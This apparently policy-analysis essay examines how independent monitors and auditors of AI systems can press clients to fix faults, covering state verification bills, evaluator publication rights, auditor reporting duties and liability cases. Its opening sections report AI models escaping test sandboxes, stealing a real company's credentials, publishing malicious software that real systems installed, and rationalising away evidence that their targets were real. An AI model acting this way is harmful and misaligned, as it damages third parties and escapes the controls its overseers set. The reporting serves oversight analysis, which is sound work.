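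After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in six runs, all linked to Irregular's environment. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and reached a database of several hundred rows. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

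The client had found the fault, but only the monitor could repair its own test environment, which reversed their usual roles. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review, and told Irregular and the three organisations four days later.

On 29 July Irregular notified OpenAI, which passed on the firm's assurance that the issues were no longer active but said that its audit was still under way (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August, and Irregular's spokesperson told reporters that there were "no current open issues" (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Two days later the firm would not say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

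Google, the fourth developer affected, confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during the same tests in May. Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July, but the public learned in stages over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). A monitor may owe each client confidentiality about its results, which could explain why Irregular did not name its clients. That duty would not stop it from telling each client privately whether the fault had affected that client's runs.

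Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the firm had switched off the affected test, reviewed the logs and begun to expand its manual checks, and that a single underlying problem had been resolved before the first public disclosure. Critics found this account hard to verify. The computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also noted that the post had no dates, no named owners for the corrective work and no criteria for checking it. A client that reported a repair this way could not expect its monitor to close the finding.

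The firm did face a difficult search. It estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, by the same rule of dividing three by the rate, a reviewer would have to examine 30,000 runs in full to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Anthropic's own review also missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that its first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as severe. Anthropic also withdrew its July diagnosis, which had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. After closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets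 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

In retests on a simulated copy of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

The company resumed outside testing only after asking testers who work with reduced safeguards to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, state the limits as instructions, and monitor each run as it happens. These measures reduce the chance of another breach, but a client can't use them to determine whether an earlier result is still valid.

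An error in the monitor's own checks could matter more to the lender than a breach. Suppose the monitor discovers in June that since March its software has been skipping long conversations, which make up 15% of those about hardship. The 300 clean conversations used to close the finding then included none from the 90 borrowers a day whose conversations were skipped, and those borrowers probably have the most complicated cases. The monitor should have to tell the lender promptly, list every report and closure that relied on the faulty sample, and repeat the checks at its own expense. The affected findings should reopen until it has done so.

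A commentary in SC Media proposes contract terms for this problem. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, listing the version of the test environment, its network access, the model and its safeguards. The tester would also have to notify a client of any serious defect in an environment used for the client's runs, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. The client could then require the tester to compare the client's past runs with the faulty configuration and report which ones were affected. The commentary calls this retrospective mapping, and argues that it would give smaller customers information that the big laboratories typically get through their evaluation partners.

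The tester can give that answer without revealing anything about other clients. It may still resist, because each affected run it lists could lead to a claim against it. The right also depends on the records being kept. The platform in the British chest X-ray study kept raw data for 30 days, and a monitor with that policy could not work out in June which conversations it had skipped in March. The lender should require the monitor to keep its test records for as long as anyone relies on the results.

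## What the monitor can do when the client does not act

A client may fail to act on a finding even when the contract sets out every duty and deadline. Suppose the finding about hardship payments reached the lender's owner on 5 March. The owner acknowledged it, the one-day deadline for an interim measure passed without one, and the monitor phoned the senior officer. By 19 March nobody has restricted the agent, repaired it or signed a risk acceptance, and about 1,700 borrowers have received false answers. The lender is reluctant to act because the fault lies in its rented model, and moving the agent to another one would cost $500,000.

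Under this contract, the monitor cannot turn the system off. It can only tell more people about the fault or take away something the lender values. The table lists its options roughly in order of the pressure they are meant to create.

| Step | Trigger | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the board | The senior officer has not acted within two working days | Directors learn what the delay costs and cannot later plead ignorance | The board may side with management |
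| Qualify the next report | The finding is still open, without a risk acceptance, when the report is due | Readers see that the agent is outside agreed limits | Only matters if someone outside the client reads the report |
| Suspend or end the service | The client withholds logs or misuses the monitor's name | The client loses its outside check | Removes the observer and saves the client the fee |
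| Withdraw a certificate | The repair deadline passes and the system fails the certificate's criteria | The client may lose customers who demand the certificate | Worthless if nobody demands it or checks it |
| Tell business customers or insurers | Harm continues after written notice to the board | People with money at stake press the client | Needs permission in the contract |
| Publish | An agreed period after notice to the board | Everyone can react, including the people harmed | Slow, irreversible, and may help attackers |
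| Report to a regulator | A law requires it, or people face serious harm | The regulator may order a stop or seek a fine | Few laws protect the monitor, and the regulator may lack the power to act |

The contract should set a date for each step, so that the monitor's account manager does not have to decide when to take it. Once the lender signs a risk acceptance, the monitor should not escalate past management, because the lender has made a decision. The acceptance does not bind a regulator, or an assurer whose criteria the agent fails.

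Writing to the board may be enough here. By the earlier estimate, each false answer costs the lender itself $40 in complaints and compensation, which adds up to $4,000 a day. After 125 days that exceeds the price of the repair. The owner may never notice, because the owner's budget covers the repair but not the complaints, while the board is responsible for both. The monitor's letter should give those figures, the date of the finding and the decision the board needs to make. The contract should let the monitor write to a named director without asking management first.

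The monitor could issue a qualified report, an idea from financial auditing, where an auditor may state that the accounts are fair except in one respect. The monitor would write that the agent stayed within agreed limits except on hardship payments, where it misled about one in six borrowers. The owner would learn nothing new from this, so the contract could require that the monthly report also go to the board's risk committee and any assurer.

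### Why ending the contract is a weak threat

Suppose the monitor charges $240,000 a year and threatens to leave unless the lender spends the $500,000. If the lender lets the monitor leave, it saves both the $500,000 and the fee. The monitor loses a customer, and the agent keeps misleading 100 borrowers a day, with nobody outside the lender counting them. If the lender hires a replacement, it can choose one that reads fewer conversations.

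The same threat is serious when a company auditor makes it, because a company listed in the United States must have audited accounts. If its auditor leaves, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, and the auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. No law requires the lender to have a monitor or to explain why one left.

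A contract can reproduce some of this. The monitor could keep receiving logs and fees for 90 days after either side gives notice, and give its open findings to the board and any successor. Because the lender can also end the contract, it could agree not to dismiss the monitor without board approval while a serious finding is open.

The monitor should leave when staying would mislead other people. If the lender sends incomplete logs and still advertises that an outside company watches its agent, a monitor that stays helps mislead people about how closely the agent is watched.

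### Withdrawing a certificate

The lender may care much more about a certificate, because other people use it to decide whether to do business with the lender. Suppose a chain of furniture shops offers the lender's loans to its customers, requires the lender's agent to hold a valid certificate, and brings the lender $3 million in profit a year. Over a single year, the $500,000 repair is cheaper than leaving the agent as it is if the chance of losing that business exceeds one in six. If the shops never check the certificate, that chance is close to zero.

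Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, if a notified body finds that a system it certified no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the system by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal. A provider whose certificate is withdrawn cannot lawfully sell the system.

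But the Act requires an outside certificate for few of the uses in Annex III. Companies that build systems to judge creditworthiness assess those systems themselves. If the lender's agent became high-risk by judging creditworthiness, there would be no certificate to withdraw.

### Ohio's House Bill 628

Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would connect the certificate to lawsuits. The state's attorney general would license IVOs, and any developer or deployer could choose to have its system verified. Each IVO would submit a plan explaining how it prescribes corrective action and checks that the company has carried it out. If the company did not take the corrective action, the IVO would have to revoke the verification.

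Because revocation is compulsory, an IVO that fears losing a customer can tell the customer that the law requires it. The IVO can also lose its own licence. The attorney general must revoke that licence if the IVO departs from its plan, including the part on corrective action, in a way that materially impairs its work, but may first allow the IVO to correct the problem.

The bill gives a verified company a rebuttable presumption against liability in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The court presumes it is not liable unless the plaintiff shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company did at least one of six things and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. One of the six is failing to carry out corrective action that the IVO prescribed. Others include misleading the IVO and hiding newly identified risks from it.

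The presumption applies only if the system was verified when the plaintiff was hurt, so the effect of ignoring an IVO depends on the date of the injury. Suppose an IVO prescribes a repair on 5 March, the company does nothing, and the IVO revokes the verification on 5 April. Someone hurt on 10 April faces no presumption, while someone hurt on 20 March does but can defeat it by proving that the company ignored the prescribed repair and that this caused the injury. The IVO's dated order would be the best evidence. The bill sets no deadline for revoking verification after a repair order, so a slow IVO would leave more victims with the harder case to prove.

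The design could also backfire. A company that knows a "prescribed" action can count against it in court will press its IVO to call the same advice a recommendation. The attorney general must also revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent, so an IVO might turn away difficult clients, which could be the ones that most need monitoring.

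The lender's borrowers would gain little from the bill. Verification is voluntary, and unexpected interest is probably neither a personal injury nor property damage. The IVO would have to report once a year what remedies it prescribed and whether companies complied, and the state would publish a redacted version, but this would come too late to help most borrowers.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. A House committee heard it three times in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* on 9 November that lawmakers from both parties were trying to pass some AI regulation before their December deadline but would probably miss it. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the legislature's two-year term lapses.

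### Similar bills in other states

Virginia came closest to Ohio's rule on revocation in a January 2026 draft. Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have required IVOs to revoke verification when a company failed to carry out corrective action, though it had no presumption against liability. The law that passed only orders a study. The law firm Williams Mullen reports that a joint legislative commission had until 1 November 2026 to submit its findings and recommendations.

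Minnesota's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, contains both the duty to revoke and the presumption. Unlike Ohio's bill, it does not list what defeats the presumption, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that ignoring a prescribed repair defeats it. The bill does not seem to have passed, since the legislature's regular session ended in May and a law firm's article on Mondaq in September described California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

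Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot in May. Companies that pass verification would get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in litigation, according to a press release from Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification organisations. The release does not cover what happens to the seal if a company ignores a finding.

New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would rely on publicity and penalties instead of a certificate. Large developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a third party every year to report whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. The verifier would have to publish a summary within 60 days, and the developer would have to let the attorney general read the full report on request. Since the RAISE Act already lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, a critical report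 could lead to a case.

The verifier would have nothing to withdraw, but it would not need that power because the state would hold its evidence. The weakness is that the report covers compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so it could miss dangerous behavior that the framework doesn't mention. The Assembly referred the bill to a committee on 29 July, and it too lapses at the end of the year.

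*Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes two state bills that require different outside checks. The Illinois bill has a third party check each year whether developers comply with their own frameworks, while the Massachusetts Senate's bill requires independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts version and OpenAI backed a narrower one.

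### California regulates the auditors

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, give the state power over the auditors but almost none over a company that ignores them.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first law, under which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as IVOs. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor records. Nobody has to hire an IVO. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to report faults its clients have not fixed.

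In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome. Mondaq's article suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the quoted wording seems neutral, so a plaintiff could also cite an audit that listed a fault the company never repaired.

The law was originally much closer to Ohio's design. An early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required certifying bodies to decertify systems that failed their requirements, and a developer with a certified system would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped both provisions.

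The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors and rules for their reports. The auditor must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, and must state what it could not assess. The report goes to the audited company, which has no deadline for acting on it. The auditor has no duty to check again or tell anyone else. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, but has no similar power over a company that ignores the report.

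The lender's monitor would probably not need to register, because the law covers audits of controls that companies need to comply with state law, not private contracts to read conversations. But the lender should copy the law's rule that an auditor may not evaluate a process it materially designed or operated for the client. A monitor that runs the lender's continuous monitoring should therefore not also certify that the monitoring works. The lender needs a separate assurer, and the contract must let the monitor send open findings to that assurer.

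Newsom then signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. Unregistered audits still become illegal on 1 January 2029.

The order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers, having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, reporting more incidents in which developers lose control of a model, and creating a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. An IVO would verify that the switch works, but the order does not propose letting the IVO operate it. The order asked only for these measures to be studied, and making them compulsory would require new legislation.

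### Evaluators who may publish

The evaluators that work with AI laboratories don't issue certificates, so they apply pressure mainly by publishing. Their right to publish has grown during 2026, as three agreements show.

| Agreement | Access | What the company may remove or delay | Power to compel a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model through an interface, a "railfree" version, and its raw reasoning | Anything, because OpenAI had to approve the post | None |
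| Anthropic and METR, October | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Narrow redactions, but no veto | None announced |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November | An agreed scope for each group | Confidential information; it may also request a delay | None announced |

The June terms come from METR (2026), which opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed and approved the text. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach, which uses third-party assessments to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. That is a reasonable purpose, but a company that can veto the text can also keep out evidence against its claims.

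Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the six METR staff to resident bank examiners, who also work inside the institution they examine. But when Anthropic does not act on METR's findings, METR can only write about what it saw, whereas bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish, so the METR agreement is the most the company has offered anyone.

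The November agreements let OpenAI's assessors publish independently, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may "request" a delay. An assessor could in principle refuse, but one that hopes for a second pilot may find it difficult to do so.

Redactions matter less if the evaluator can state publicly how much they hide. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR lists the non-public material it used, including five passages missing from Anthropic's public report, and tries to mark where that material affected its conclusions. A lender's monitor could attach a similar statement to any report that leaves the company.

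### Whether METR's publications changed anything

METR's review of Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could automate AI research gives some evidence that publication works. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated changes, and it expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match. So an outside reviewer with no formal power seems to have brought about changes to a company's safety document.

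Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

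The reviewer showed its independence in this case. Anthropic had given it access and supplied the evidence, yet the reviewer told the public that the evidence it could not publish made the company look worse. Under the June terms with OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers could have blocked such a statement.

It is much less clear that publication can force a repair. METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and its review appeared about three months after the date it assessed, which is a long time if a fault is doing harm every day. A company can also answer criticism of a report by writing a better report, which is easier than improving its monitoring. One review cannot show whether the monitoring itself has improved, so the useful test is what METR finds the next time it looks. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also becomes weaker as the models become more capable, so the company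 cannot rely on it for long.

Publication puts more pressure on the client when readers can act on it. Borrowers who learned that the lender's agent misstates interest could phone a branch or borrow elsewhere. Few members of the public can respond to a flaw in a laboratory's internal monitoring, though legislators, journalists and employees might.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on employees who will talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

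OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

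Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern with an evaluator. A company also has a legitimate reason to control confidential information, because a laboratory that could not enforce any rules would probably let fewer evaluators in.

Whoever is right, employees at OpenAI may now think twice before answering an evaluator's question, and the evaluator cannot know what they leave out. The remedy is for the monitor and the client to agree in advance who may tell the monitor what. At the lender, the contract could let anyone in the AI or credit policy teams answer the monitor's questions about an open finding. The lender would promise not to discipline them for honest answers and would list the few things they may not share, such as passwords and borrowers' account details.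 Employees who followed that list would not have to guess which rule a manager might cite against them later.

### When auditors must report

American company auditors have a stronger tool than publication because Congress made reporting compulsory. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 1995, applies when a listed company's auditor comes across information suggesting an illegal act.

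The auditor must first determine whether the act probably happened and how it affects the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. It must then report its conclusions to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the auditor expects to depart from its standard report or resign because of that failure.

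The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns. The law bars private lawsuits against the auditor over what the report contains.

The lender's contract could follow the same sequence. The monitor writes to the board, which has two working days to confirm that the lender has restricted the agent or signed a risk acceptance. If it does not, the monitor may send the finding to the consumer credit regulator. The lender would do best to write to the regulator itself, so that it can explain its plan. In the contract, the lender can also promise not to sue the monitor over an accurate report made in good faith, but this cannot protect the monitor from claims by others, such as the model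 supplier.

The copy is useful even on its own. A monitor that gets no reply after writing to a board does not know whether the directors acted without telling it or never read the letter. If the lack of a reply triggers the next step, the monitor can proceed without knowing which happened.

Auditors have rarely used section 10A. The US General Accounting Office counted only about 30 reports to the SEC from 1996 to the spring of 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The threat may work, so that boards act before the auditor has to report. Or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusion that triggers the duty, because it requires them to judge both that an act was illegal and that the company's response was inadequate. The count is consistent with both explanations, but it suggests tying a monitor's duty to facts the monitor can establish itself, such as the rate of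 false answers and a missed deadline. The lender's monitor should not have to decide whether the lender has broken consumer credit law.

Hardly any AI laws copy section 10A. The federal discussion draft provides for referral to the Attorney General, but the California laws and the Ohio bill, as introduced, do not require an assurer to tell the authorities promptly that a named client has left a dangerous fault in place.

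### Confidentiality

Clients object that they will not give a monitor full logs if it might later pass on what it finds. The objection is serious because a monitor that receives only half the conversations may never discover the fault. Under the GDPR, a monitor that handles borrowers' personal data for the lender can also generally use it only as the lender instructs, unless the law requires otherwise, so it could not give the conversations to the furniture chain or a newspaper.

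The monitor rarely needs to disclose the logs. The furniture chain needs to know only which agent is affected, what kind of false answer it gives, how often, and since when. None of these facts identifies a borrower or reveals the lender's prompt. The contract can limit disclosure to them, name the recipients, and give the lender five days to correct errors and add a response. It should list a regulator ahead of the public as a recipient, since a regulator can keep the rest of the finding confidential and can order the lender to act.

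Some clients will still refuse but may accept a narrower version, in which the monitor states only whether the certificate or the monitoring contract is still in force. A customer who learns that either has been suspended can then ask the lender why.

### The client pays the monitor

The other objection is that a company rarely punishes its own customers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, argued that the state cannot let industry "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Under SB 813, however, the client can still choose and pay its monitor. A monitor that withdraws certificates will find it harder to sell new ones, and a client can choose a more lenient competitor.

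An experiment in India suggests that this concern is well founded and that better payment rules help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

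The study covers pollution readings, where a second instrument can settle a disagreement. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Still, it is better evidence than exists for AI audits, and it shows that honest findings can change what a client does when a regulator also receives them.

The American laws adopt weaker versions of these rules. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. New York's bill also bans fees that depend on the result, and forbids either side from holding a financial stake in the other. Ohio's bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Under all three, the company still chooses who examines it, although New York's bill would require it to choose from an accredited list from 2029.

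Private parties cannot easily create a central fund, but the lender can get some of the same benefit. It could hire the monitor for two years at a fixed fee and have the head of risk, not the owner of the agent, choose the monitor and approve its invoices. It could also pay a second firm each quarter to reread 100 conversations that the monitor had reviewed. If the monitor missed one false answer in five, and the sample contained 15 false answers, the second firm would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that the monitor had missed.

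## Who pays when a known fault causes harm

A borrower who pays unexpected interest because of a false hardship answer will normally claim against the lender. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The lender is likewise unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its agent, but it may try to recover some of the money from its monitor. The lender's chances depend on what the monitor knew and how it responded.

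| What the monitor did | Who is most exposed | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault | The lender, to borrowers; the monitor, to the lender, if it was careless | Sampling misses rare faults even when the readers do everything right |
| Found the fault and did not report it | The monitor, to the lender | A cap or exclusion in the contract, which a court may refuse to apply |
| Reported the fault, and the lender did nothing | The lender, to borrowers and regulators | It had reasonable grounds to dispute the finding |
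| Stopped the agent without good reason | The monitor, to the lender | The facts met the trigger in the contract |

A monitor that misses a fault has not necessarily done anything wrong, because a daily sample of 30 conversations will usually miss a rare one. But the hardship fault would show up in the sample almost every day, so a monitor that missed it for a week either did not read the conversations or read them badly. To recover its losses, the lender must also show that it would have acted on a report, which is difficult if it has ignored earlier ones.

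Suppose instead that the monitor confirms the fault on 5 March, but its account manager holds the finding back until the contract renews on 15 March. Another 1,000 borrowers get false answers and lose about $200,000 in total. By the earlier estimate, the lender bears only $40 of each borrower's $200 loss, so it can claim about $40,000 from the monitor. The borrowers bear the other $160,000 unless they claim it from the lender or find a way to sue the monitor themselves.

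Once the monitor delivers its finding, most of the risk moves to the lender, because a borrower's lawyer can use the dated report to show that the lender knew about the fault. The monitor may still be liable if it did not write to the board as the contract required.

A mistaken stop mostly costs the lender money. If the monitor wrongly blocks the hardship topic for three days, the lender spends $14,400 on staff, and a full shutdown would cost far more. A monitor that followed the agreed trigger has kept to the contract even if the answers later prove correct, which is another reason to write the trigger down.

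### Terms that shift the loss

A monitor that drafts its own contract will probably include most of the following terms.

| Term | How it typically reads for a monitor | What the lender might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty (a promise about the work) | The monitor will use reasonable skill and care, and does not promise to find every fault | The same, plus duties it can count, such as 30 conversations a day and same-day notice of serious faults |
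| Liability cap | The monitor pays no more than the fees for the past 12 months | A higher cap for data leaks, and none for withholding a confirmed fault |
| Exclusion | The monitor does not pay for lost profits, indirect losses or the client's decisions about a finding | Wording that keeps compensation to borrowers outside the exclusion |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) | The client covers the monitor if borrowers sue it | An exception where the monitor's own carelessness caused the claim |

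The lender should accept a warranty of care, because nobody who reads only a sample can promise to find every fault. But general carelessness is hard to prove, so the lender also needs specific duties whose performance it can count.

The liability cap deserves more debate. If a court made the lender compensate borrowers in full, the fault would cost it $20,000 a day, and a cap equal to the monitor's annual fee of $240,000 would cover 12 days. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), which advises companies that buy AI, suggests setting the cap at a multiple of the fee, based on how sensitive the data is and how foreseeable the harm is. It also suggests leaving data breaches and wilful misconduct uncapped, or applying a "supercap", a higher limit for particular kinds of harm. A supercap of three times the fee would cover 36 days.

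Suppliers argue that responsibility should fall on whoever has control, and Mondaq's guide to both sides of AI contracts supports this view. That is a good reason not to make a monitor pay for the lender's failure to repair its agent. But the monitor alone decides whether to send a finding it has already confirmed, so by the same principle, its liability for losses caused by withholding one should not have a low cap.

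### Alarm companies and gross negligence

Alarm companies are in a simpler version of the monitor's position, because they receive a signal from a building but cannot put out the fire. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (1992), the New York Court of Appeals considered a fire in a 42-storey Manhattan building. The building's engineer phoned the alarm company, Holmes Protection, to have the system switched back on, unaware that Holmes had already done so. The dispatcher misunderstood and thought the customer wanted it off. Fire signals began arriving within ten minutes, and the dispatcher ignored them.

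The owner sued Holmes and others for more than $7 million. Holmes's contract excluded liability for negligence, and a second clause limited any payment to $250 or 10% of the annual charge, whichever was less. The court held that such clauses protect a company from liability for ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, meaning conduct that shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. It left it to a trial to decide whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent.

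The court also let the other alarm-related companies the owner had sued seek a contribution from Holmes for ordinary negligence. Similarly, if the lender sues its model supplier, the supplier might claim a share of the damages from the AI monitor, and the cap in the lender's contract may not protect the monitor.

Later cases show how bad the conduct has to be to defeat a liability limit. In 1993 the New York Court of Appeals ruled for an alarm company whose system allegedly had a "major vulnerability" at a likely entry point for burglars. The New York Appellate Division applied the limit in a case where an employee twice failed to respond to a possible burglary signal despite hourly reminders. It found the employee clearly negligent, but not grossly negligent.

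The result was different when alarm companies allegedly knew about a fault. Over a weekend in March 2004, burglars cut into the vault of Abacus, a New York bank, and took about $590,000 in cash and $927,000 worth of customers' property. Abacus said that its two alarm companies, ADT and Diebold, had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning but did not investigate or tell the bank. An expert counted 17 phone line failures in the three months before the burglary. In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (2012), the New York Court of Appeals held that these allegations, which the bank had not yet had to prove, would amount to gross negligence if true, so the $250 limit would not apply.

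Diebold still avoided liability because its contract required Abacus to buy insurance and look only to its insurer for losses, and the court enforced that promise. Another New York decision held that such a clause, called a waiver of subrogation, also stops the insurer from recovering its payout from the alarm company, even if the insurer alleges gross negligence. ADT had no such clause and had to defend the contract claim. Abacus could not sue over its customers' losses on the facts it had pleaded.

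These are New York cases, and other legal systems apply different rules. English courts, for instance, may ask whether a cap in a company's standard terms is reasonable.

### A security firm sued by its client

Affinity Gaming, which owned 11 American casinos, learned in October 2013 that customers' payment card data had been stolen. It hired Trustwave to investigate, choosing the firm from a list of acceptable investigators supplied by its insurer. Trustwave finished in January 2014. In April, the accounting firm Ernst & Young told Affinity that its systems still contained malware, according to Trader (2016), in *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*. SecurityWeek reported that Affinity sued Trustwave in December 2015, alleging that it had looked at only a small part of Affinity's systems. Trustwave disputed the allegations.

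In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity's claims for breach of contract and fraud proceed, and dismissed its gross negligence claim but allowed Affinity to rewrite it. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* (2015), which tracks coverage of the case, lists nothing later than this ruling. No published judgment appears to have decided whether Trustwave did its work badly, so the case is a weak precedent for either side.

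The Trustwave case suggests that a monitor's sales pitch can create more legal risk than its contract. The fraud claims rested on what Trustwave had said about its abilities and about having removed the threat, and American courts are generally reluctant to let a company cap its liability for its own fraud. An AI monitor that advertises "complete coverage" but reads 30 conversations a day would risk the same claim.

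The case probably mattered more as a threat. Lawyers quoted in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Saikali Discusses Data Breach Targets Suing Cyberforensic Firms With Law360* (2016) thought contract limits made cyberforensic firms less attractive to sue than they looked. Ian Birdsey, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Cost of data breach investigations might rise in light of US case* (2016), expected that firms worried about lawsuits would take longer to investigate and that clients might pay more.

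### The breast implant certifier

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP systematically deceived TÜV, that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, and that TÜV's job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. The EU's Court of Justice had partly agreed in 2017, holding that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must investigate if there are signs that a device may not comply.

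PIP's purchasing records contained a clear sign that it was using unapproved gel. It bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. The auditors had checked the purchasing department. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed it.

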